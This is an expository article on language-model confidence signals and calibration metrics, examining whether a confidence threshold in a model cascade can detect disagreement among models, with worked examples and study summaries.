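# Confidence thresholds as a detector of disagreement among language models

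## What a confidence threshold is asked to detect

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence at which a system relies on a language model's answer. The system treats any answer below it as doubtful. Models from different companies often answer the same question differently. A publisher might, for example, check factual claims with one model, accepting its answer when confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise putting the claim to another model. This arrangement, called a cascade, saves money because most claims need only one call. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) examines a cascade for scoring educational assessments in which small models give the first score.

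The publisher's rule assumes that one model's confidence in its own answer can help predict what a different model would answer. This is plausible, because a hard claim may be hard for every model. But a model produces its confidence score without reference to other models, so the assumption needs testing. The result may depend on which score the system uses and what the publisher wants to detect.

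### Three signals

Stated confidence is a number or phrase, such as "90% sure", that a model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Many papers call it verbalized confidence. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and a program can read it from the model's output where the provider allows access. Sample agreement is the share of repeated answers from one model that match, so nine identical answers out of ten give 0.9.

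Each signal involves choices that affect its value. For an answer of several tokens, the calculation usually starts with the product of their probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the common correction, which takes the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66 without the correction and 0.9 with it, so the answer passes the publisher's threshold only with the correction.

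According to *Not One Belief* (2026), papers on multi-turn conversations treat a model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer text as interchangeable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against this because a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse.

### Three targets

A threshold might detect any of these:

- **Error:** the model's answer is wrong.
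- **Change:** the model would give a different answer if someone repeated the question or challenged the reply.
- **Dissent:** at least one other model gives a different answer to the same question.

Most research on confidence concerns error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes that expressed confidence should instead mean that the model would probably repeat its answer, whether or not the answer is right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model answers a question, receives advice from another model and answers again. The study counts any difference between the two answers as a change of mind.

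Neither meaning covers disagreement among models, since a model can give the same answer every time while every other model contradicts it. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model's own answers hardly vary, other models disagree with it more when it is wrong than when it is right.

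### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 0.8 are correct. Discrimination is how well a score ranks the cases a system should flag above those it should not. A model that gives 0.8 on every question and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A threshold of 0.9 flags all its answers and a threshold of 0.7 flags none, so no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

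Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

The constant model fills one bin, where the gap is zero, so its ECE is zero. The choice of bins affects the result for less tidy models, which is one reason many researchers prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

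Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The constant model scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Guessing at random among four options and stating 0.25 confidence each time gives 0.1875 on average. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 0.1875 as a baseline for stated confidence, and five of the fifteen models they tested scored worse. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, so it is a fair overall grade but a poor way to find out which of the two a model lacks.

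AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case that the system should flag has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen case that it should not, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The constant model also gets 0.5, because it gives every case the same score.

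A model can also separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that gives 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong, and is right on 80% of questions, has an AUROC of 1. Yet its ECE and Brier score are both about 0.19, and its Brier score is worse than the constant model's. A threshold of 0.985 would catch all of its errors, while the publisher's threshold of 0.9 would catch none. A high AUROC therefore means that some useful threshold exists, but it doesn't show where that threshold is.

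Real models differ a good deal on this point. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, three small models stated lower confidence, on average, where human raters had split over a score than where the raters were unanimous:

| Model | Raters unanimous | Raters split |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Gemini Lite | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| GPT Nano | 0.824 | 0.769 |

All three scores carry some information about the raters. But a fixed cut-off of 0.9 would probably flag very different shares of the three models' answers, because it falls between Claude Haiku's two averages, below both of Gemini Lite's and above both of GPT Nano's.

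Yona and colleagues put typical published AUROCs for detecting errors in factual question answering at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85.

AUROC works for any yes-or-no target, so an analyst can test the same score against error, change and dissent. ECE is less suited to change and dissent, because stated confidence is meant to estimate the chance of being right. It can differ from the rate at which other models agree without being miscalibrated.

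How well a confidence signal performs can depend on what it is used to predict. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence on a scale of ten labelled levels. Each model later saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65, but its AUROC for predicting the later decision was 0.05 to 0.26 higher. Token probability did better on correctness (0.62 to 0.80) and showed no consistent advantage for predicting the decision. Withdrawing an answer differs slightly from changing it, but is much closer to that than to being wrong.

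Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found a similar split in content moderation. He audited a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments, each with a record of what share of human raters had called it toxic. The model's confidence did not help find the quarter of comments that divided the raters most (AUROC 0.46), but it was the best available signal for choosing which automatic decisions were risky enough to pass to a person. The exact AUROC deserves little weight, because the sample deliberately over-represents contested comments and the figure rose to 0.56 on a subset of 435. The study also measured disagreement among people, not among language models. Even so, a score that is useful for identifying risky decisions can be nearly useless for the similar-sounding task of finding disagreement.

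### The threshold as a detector

To test the rule, the publisher could run both models on 100 claims regardless of confidence. Suppose the first model answers 80 of them with confidence of 0.9 or above, and the second model disagrees with it on 16 of those 80 and on 12 of the other 20.

| First model's confidence | Second model dissents | Second model agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 (flagged) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
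| 0.9 or above (accepted) | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims on which dissent occurs, which here is 12 of 20, or 60%. Recall is the share of all dissents that the rule flags, which here is 12 of 28, or 43%. The other 8 flagged claims are false alarms, since the models agree on them, and they make up 11% of the 72 agreements.

The confidence threshold is useful for choosing which claims to check with a second model, but it is a weak warning system for disagreement. The second model disagrees with 60% of flagged claims, compared with 28% of all claims, so checking flagged claims finds disagreement about twice as often as checking claims at random. However, the threshold misses more disagreements than it catches, and the second model still contradicts one in five accepted answers.

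Raising the threshold flags more claims, which can raise recall but not lower it, and usually causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. If the publisher knows only whether each claim's confidence was above or below 0.9, the area is 0.66.

Precision also depends on how common dissent is. If recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same but the second model dissented on only 5% of claims, precision would fall from 60% to about 17%, while AUROC would not change. For such imbalanced data, *ChainUQ* (2026) recommends the precision–recall curve, which plots precision at each level of recall.

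The table counts dissent, not whether claims are true. The same 20 flagged claims could yield quite different figures if the columns were headed "wrong" and "right".

### Counting disagreement

With two models, dissent is a yes-or-no matter. With a panel of several models there is more than one way to count. *Any dissent* records whether at least one answer differs from the others. *Pairwise disagreement* is the share of all pairs of models whose answers differ. *Vote entropy* measures how widely the answers spread. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used it with six models that labelled transcripts of tutoring sessions. If p_c is the share of the n models that choose label c, their normalized version is

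D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 1, when no two do. Six models can divide in ways that these measures treat quite differently:

| Split of six answers | Any dissent | Pairs that disagree | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | no | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| 5–1 | yes | 5 of 15 | 0.25 |
| 3–3 | yes | 9 of 15 | 0.39 |
| 2–2–2 | yes | 12 of 15 | 0.61 |
| all different | yes | 15 of 15 | 1 |

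The any-dissent measure treats a single outlier the same as complete disagreement, and adding a model to the panel can never lower it. Vote entropy is hard to compare between tasks with different numbers of options, since six models can never exceed 0.39 on a true-or-false question.

Krippendorff's alpha summarizes a panel's agreement over a whole set of questions and corrects for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

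α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed and Dₑ the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value indicates systematic disagreement. Versions for ordered scales give more weight to distant answers, so that "true" against "false" costs more than "true" against "mostly true". By convention researchers require at least 0.80; Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's advice that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit, and only for tentative conclusions.

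Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, it can be low even when models agree on most items. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and differ on 10. If their answers divide evenly between yes and no, alpha is 0.80. If 90% of the answers are yes, alpha drops to 0.45 because chance alone would produce much more agreement. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), in which three models classified arguments, reports this effect in genres where one label dominates. Across the whole collection, the models were unanimous on 79% of items, and alpha was 0.71.

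Alpha can also be fairly high when at least one model dissents on a large share of questions. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, five models split on 63% of fact-checks, with an alpha of 0.77. Alpha gives no value for a single question, so a test of a threshold has to use one of the other counts.

### Disagreement, error and ambiguity

When a second model disagrees with the first, either one may be wrong, and models that agree may all be wrong. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models split on 155 cases. They were all wrong together on 89, and comparing the models could not have exposed any of these errors.

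Models may disagree because one lacks a fact that another has, so disagreement alone does not show that a question is ambiguous. But unclear questions and rules do seem to cause some of it. When He and colleagues compared three models' labels with those of experts, accuracy generally fell as disagreement rose. They then had experts label 120 contested passages and explain their choices, and another model rewrote the labelling rules from those explanations. On the labels that had caused the most disagreement, the models' F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) rose from 0.295 to 0.568. The same models did the labelling before and after, so much of the difficulty must have come from the written rules.

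The distinction affects what the publisher does next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest abstaining when the input is ambiguous, and retrieving information or training the model further when it lacks knowledge. The publisher cannot determine which case applies from the number of dissenting answers alone.

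## Confidence that a model states about itself

Stated confidence is the easiest of the three signals for the publisher to obtain. The model writes it as text, so the method works with any provider and often needs no extra call. But the model generates a stated "90%" the same way it generates the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that answers given with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten.

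### Ways of asking

Most researchers ask the model to state its confidence as a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ended every multiple-choice question by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain, 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. The model returned its answer and the number together. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models divide probability among all the options and used the highest probability as the confidence. Other researchers ask for words. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) offered five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and converted each to a fixed probability.

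The request can also come after the answer. A second call shows the model its own answer and asks how likely it is to be right. In a variant called P(True), the program asks whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

P(True) is the token probability of the model's verdict on the answer, rather than of the answer text. For this reason, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) counts it as a form of stated confidence.

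When a model reasons at length before answering, researchers can also choose whether to ask for its confidence before or after the reasoning. Beforehand, the model predicts how its attempt will go, while afterwards it judges a finished answer, usually with the reasoning still in view. The two ratings could differ a good deal, since working on a problem can show that it is harder than it looked.

### Early findings

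Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, trace the subject to a few papers. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers through measures such as P(True). Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence an instruction-following model states as a number can be a better guide than the probability of its answer text. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong and colleagues compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that models were often overconfident, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

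Since then, reasoning models have made stated confidence more important. A reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it, and many providers do not reveal token probabilities. Researchers have also started training models to state their confidence more accurately, and asking whether the stated numbers estimate correctness at all.

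### Stated confidence and correctness

Language models still tend to be overconfident. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The direction of the error depended on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school admission test, where they scored 58.6% on average. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

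Psychologists have long known that people, too, become more overconfident as questions get harder. The simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy directly, while confidence follows only loosely. This would produce the pattern even without a general tendency to overstate confidence. The pattern makes a fixed threshold less reliable on hard claims, where the publisher most needs a second opinion.

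To vary difficulty without changing the task, Michael and colleagues told each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to state the probability that its guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which could be checked against US life tables. At one year, the hardest setting, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. Over the whole test, five reasoning models were much better calibrated than six ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

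The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means roughly that a model stated the same confidence however hard the question was. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. So at least some models can lower their stated confidence when a question is visibly harder. In this test, however, the prompt gave the required precision, which made the difficulty unusually easy to detect.

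*Confidence Bench* has less obvious cues. Its 200 private questions fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models each answered every question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A single human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

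Brier scores also reward accuracy, so it helps to compare each score with that of a model that always states its own average accuracy as its confidence. If that accuracy is a, the model scores a(1 − a). The last column below gives this value, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
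| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the best Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro is right more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 gains more from varying its confidence between questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating the same confidence on every question. Flash-Lite's stated confidence was almost always near 25 or between 80 and 100, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence.

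Even the good scores call for some caution, because a model can do fairly well on this benchmark by recognizing which kind of question it faces and stating a confidence of 25 on the unknowable ones. Factual claims submitted to a publisher are less likely to fall into such distinct types.

A harder test is whether a model can predict which unsolved problems it will solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. It stated a probability for each before the attempts began. The researchers later removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly worded, which left 87. They accepted a solution only if its proof was formalized in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

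The model's probabilities averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 |

The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by stating 0.5 for every problem. Its ranking of the problems still had some value, with an AUROC of 0.714. The 17 problems rated at 0.75 or above yielded four solutions, and the other 70 yielded five. A mathematician with limited time could reasonably start with the highest-rated problems, but should ignore the stated probabilities.

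Nine solutions are too few to establish the AUROC precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. Even that interval assumes the problems are independent, but some of the nine shared a method of proof. The model also chose the problems, so the study could not show how it behaves when its stated confidence is below 50%.

The most favourable results come from much easier questions. Meyer and colleagues gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and had each model return an answer and a confidence together. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Agreement with three further samples reached only 0.765 and 0.790, although it takes more computation.

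The study is very small, though. After the researchers dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had nine errors and Sonnet had eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.11. Automatic marking had also failed to recognize several correct answers. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and corrected the marking of four answers for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, which made the models look more accurate and better calibrated.

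These AUROCs are far above the 0.53 to 0.65 that Kumaran obtained from four non-reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. The models, the questions and the form of the request all differ, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. Difficulty probably contributes, since Meyer and colleagues' models were right more than 90% of the time, while Kumaran's never reached 65%. On easy questions, the few that a model cannot answer may be easier to spot.

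### Saturation

The publisher's rule works only if scores spread out enough for a threshold to divide them. Stated confidence often doesn't, because of saturation, the crowding of scores into a few high values. Of the 15,000 scores that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg collected from five small Qwen2.5 models on a 0–100 scale, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, stated 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

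Reasoning models also state high confidence in wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per math problem from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and confidences for both wrong and right answers clustered near the top of the scale.

With saturation, a small change in the threshold can send many more claims to the second model. If a model states a confidence of exactly 0.95 for half of its answers, raising the threshold from 0.94 to 0.96 sends that half to the second model, and no threshold in between would send only a quarter. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, so many answers had confidence at the top of the scale that no threshold could accept a useful share of the right answers without also accepting 24% of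 the wrong ones.

The publisher could recalibrate the stated confidence by collecting claims with known answers, finding how often the model is right at each stated value, and replacing the value with that frequency. This corrects the values, but it cannot separate answers that the model gave the same score.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg's audit shows why a good ECE can hide the difficulty. They used a standard decomposition of the Brier score, with answers in bins as for ECE:

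Brier score ≈ reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²
- resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · (accuracyₖ − overall accuracy)²
- uncertainty = overall accuracy · (1 − overall accuracy)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better, while resolution measures how much accuracy varies between bins, so higher is better. A score whose bins all have the same accuracy has a resolution of zero and cannot help the publisher choose what to check.

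On 842 questions, stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among ten samples. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, about half as high. But its resolution was also half as high (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse. The figures for stated confidence come from the five labels, apparently after recalibration for each combination of model and task. In nine of ten combinations, the recalibrated score never exceeded 0.5. Its ECE was low because the score stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28%.

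These models all belong to one older family and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current commercial models, but the warning about ECE applies to any model.

### Rating the alternatives

As a remedy, Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose asking the model about answers it did not give. They suspected that a model with little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt contains, a tendency they call suggestibility. For example, a model might state 60% confidence that an actor was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% confidence that the same actor was born in 1990, though at most one can be true.

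In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 TriviaQA questions and rated several alternative answers to each. The ratings for a question added up to more, on average, when the model's own answer was wrong than when it was right, although the model did rate many wrong answers near zero. If the model simply lacked confidence on questions it could not answer correctly, the ratings for those questions would have added up to less.

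Their method, called DINCO, turns this into a correction:

1. The model answers the question and generates several alternatives. A search through its most probable outputs finds these efficiently; without access to token probabilities, the program asks the model for a list.
2. The model rates the answer and each alternative in separate prompts, so that it cannot adjust the ratings to add up to 1.
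3. A small language model trained to recognize contradiction and entailment reduces the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or are compatible with the answer.
4. The program divides the answer's rating by the weighted total.

If s(c₀) is the rating of the answer, s(c) the rating of an alternative, and u(c) and d(c) are its weights for being unique and for contradicting the answer, then

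adjusted confidence = s(c₀) / max(1, s(c₀) + Σ s(c) · u(c) · d(c))

Suppose the model rates its answer at 0.9 and two distinct alternatives at 0.8 and 0.7. The total is 2.4, so the adjusted confidence is 0.9/2.4 = 0.375. If it instead rates the alternatives at 0.05 and 0.02, the total is below 1 and the answer's confidence stays at 0.9. The answer would pass the publisher's threshold in both cases before the adjustment, but only in the second case after it.

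DINCO then averages the adjusted figure with sample agreement. With five alternatives and five samples, it gave these results:

| Model and questions | ECE, P(True) | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.387 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.189 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.864 |
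| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.300 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.762 |

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions written to be hard for leading models. DINCO also reduced saturation. On Qwen3-8B, a third of answer pairs had identical P(True) values, but almost none had identical DINCO scores.

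The gain is much less convincing where a publisher can read only the model's text. There, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used the model's stated confidence instead of P(True) and had the model list its own alternatives. For GPT-4.1, the ECE was a respectable 0.161, but the AUROC was 0.605, compared with 0.750 for plain sample agreement, which needs no alternatives. So on this model, the text-only version mostly corrects the size of the confidence numbers and does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

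DINCO has a model rate rival answers, so it might predict disagreement among models better than ordinary stated confidence does. If a model gives high ratings to three incompatible answers, another model seems likely to choose a different one of the three. This is a guess, because Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested only correctness.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

A publisher who sets a confidence threshold also has to choose how to word the request for confidence, because the wording can change which claims pass. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers to their 99 TriviaQA questions fixed and asked for confidence again with two other prompts. One paraphrased the original request, and the other asked how likely the answer was to be wrong. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

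The changes concern confidence requested after the answer, whereas the excellent AUROCs came from confidence stated with it. The two requests gave different results even when the wording stayed the same. When DeepSeek reviewed its answers, its confidence averaged only 0.776, though 90.9% of the answers were right, and its AUROC dropped slightly, to 0.920. Sonnet's AUROC rose to 0.959, so neither procedure was better for both models.

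Ghosh and colleagues found far greater instability in their small models. They asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a decision to answer or pass. They had predicted that if all three formats measured the same thing, each pair would have a rank correlation of at least 0.60. The highest correlation was 0.247, and the correlation between the numbers and the decisions was slightly negative.

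In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass earned nothing. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model acting on a stated confidence of 90 or more should never have passed, but the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated that much confidence. At least for these models, a stated confidence above the publisher's threshold did not reflect a stable degree of belief.

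### Correctness and commitment

Kumaran's experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence is a better measure of commitment, meaning its readiness to stand by its answer, than of correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and scale, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer than for predicting whether the answer was correct. The difference was also positive in 15 of 16 cases in tests of four reasoning models.

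This difference could have a simple explanation that involves no separate "commitment". Suppose stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model withdraws any answer whose confidence is below some internal cut-off. Confidence would then predict very well whether the model withdraws an answer, because it determines that decision, but it would predict correctness only as well as the noise allows.

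Kumaran tested this by removing from stated confidence everything that token probability could account for, then checking whether the remainder predicted the model's decision and the correctness of its answer. Noise should predict neither, while further evidence about the answer should predict both. In the four non-reasoning models, the remainder predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was at chance on correctness, at 0.49. Part of stated confidence therefore seems to reflect commitment unrelated to whether the answer is right. This argument assumes that token probability is a good stand-in for the model's evidence, which is less plausible for reasoning models.

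Kumaran also examined how Gemma 4 31B produces its stated confidence. Earlier work had found that the model's internal state just after the end of the answer helps determine the confidence it then states. He trained simple classifiers on this state, before the prompt had mentioned withdrawing the answer. They predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer (AUROC of about 0.94) much better than whether the answer was correct (about 0.66). Shifting the model's internal state in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed the rate of withdrawals. The stated confidence and the decision to withdraw therefore appear to have a common source.

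*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models use such internal signals. Four models first answered multiple-choice questions, then saw the same questions with an added option to abstain. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did.

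To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and computed the average difference between the model's internal states on the two sets. Adding this difference to the model's internal states on new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more often. Because the researchers had measured confidence by token probability when choosing the questions, the intervention shows that internal confidence drives abstention but doesn't show that stated confidence does. Stated confidence did help predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token probability, but it predicted correctness less well than token probability did.

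Stated confidence is still somewhat informative. In all of Kumaran's tests, models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, so a model's commitment to an answer is some evidence that the answer is correct. For the publisher, though, high stated confidence is better evidence that the model will stand by a claim than that the claim is correct.

### Training for better numbers

Developers can try to improve stated confidence during training. In reinforcement learning a model generates many responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A method called RLCR adds a penalty for bad confidence to the usual score for a right answer. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

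R = z − (c − z)²

A confident right answer earns 1, a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when the stated confidence c equals p, the true chance that the answer is right, so the model does best by stating p. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. At c = p the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model cannot gain by choosing answers that are less likely to be right.

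Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematical problems, then tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, including trivia, reading and general reasoning. They also tried their own preparatory stage, CalibSFT.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
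| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

RLCR improved all four figures, but saturation persisted. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a harder mathematical benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC did not rise during training, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in their benchmark results.

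One possible explanation for the saturation is that, in reinforcement learning, the model learns only from the numbers it states. Training raises or lowers the probability of stating a given number in proportion to how often the model states it, so a model that almost never says 0.3 has almost no chance to learn when 0.3 would be right.

CalibSFT therefore trains the model to use the whole confidence scale before RLCR begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30% of the responses are right, the target is 0.65 for a right response and 0.15 for a wrong one. They then select examples so that every target value is equally common, and train the model to state these targets as its confidence.

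The full procedure gave the best results on both groups of tasks, but it helped less outside mathematics. AUROC rose by 0.144 on the mathematical benchmarks and by 0.056 on the others. CalibSFT alone lowered AUROC on the non-mathematical tasks from 0.657 to 0.612, while nearly halving the ECE. The model had become worse at identifying its own errors there, but a publisher who saw only the ECE would think it had clearly improved.

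Such training is also of limited help in detecting disagreement, because the reward depends only on whether the model's own answer is right. It does not directly encourage the model to lower its confidence where other models would disagree.

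## Confidence read from token probabilities

At each step of an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs the model selects one token. The model already computes these probabilities to produce the answer, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. But each probability applies to a single token, and the publisher needs one number for the whole answer.

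### From tokens to one score

Suppose the publisher asks who wrote the novel *Babbitt*, and the model answers "Sinclair Lewis" in three tokens, "Sin", "clair" and "Lewis", with probabilities of 0.6, 0.99 and 0.95. Most of the doubt is in the first token, where the model gives 0.3 to the start of "Upton Sinclair" and 0.1 to the start of "Theodore Dreiser". *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) gives most of the common formulas, and the table applies them to this answer. In the formulas, pₜ is the probability of the t-th token given the question and the tokens before it, T is the number of tokens, and logarithms are natural.

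| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | Σₜ log pₜ | −0.57 |
| Sequence probability | exp(Σₜ log pₜ) | 0.56 |
| Length-normalized probability | exp((1/T) Σₜ log pₜ) | 0.83 |
| Mean token entropy | (1/T) Σₜ [−Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)] | 0.38 |
| Option letter, raw | P(A) | 0.60 |
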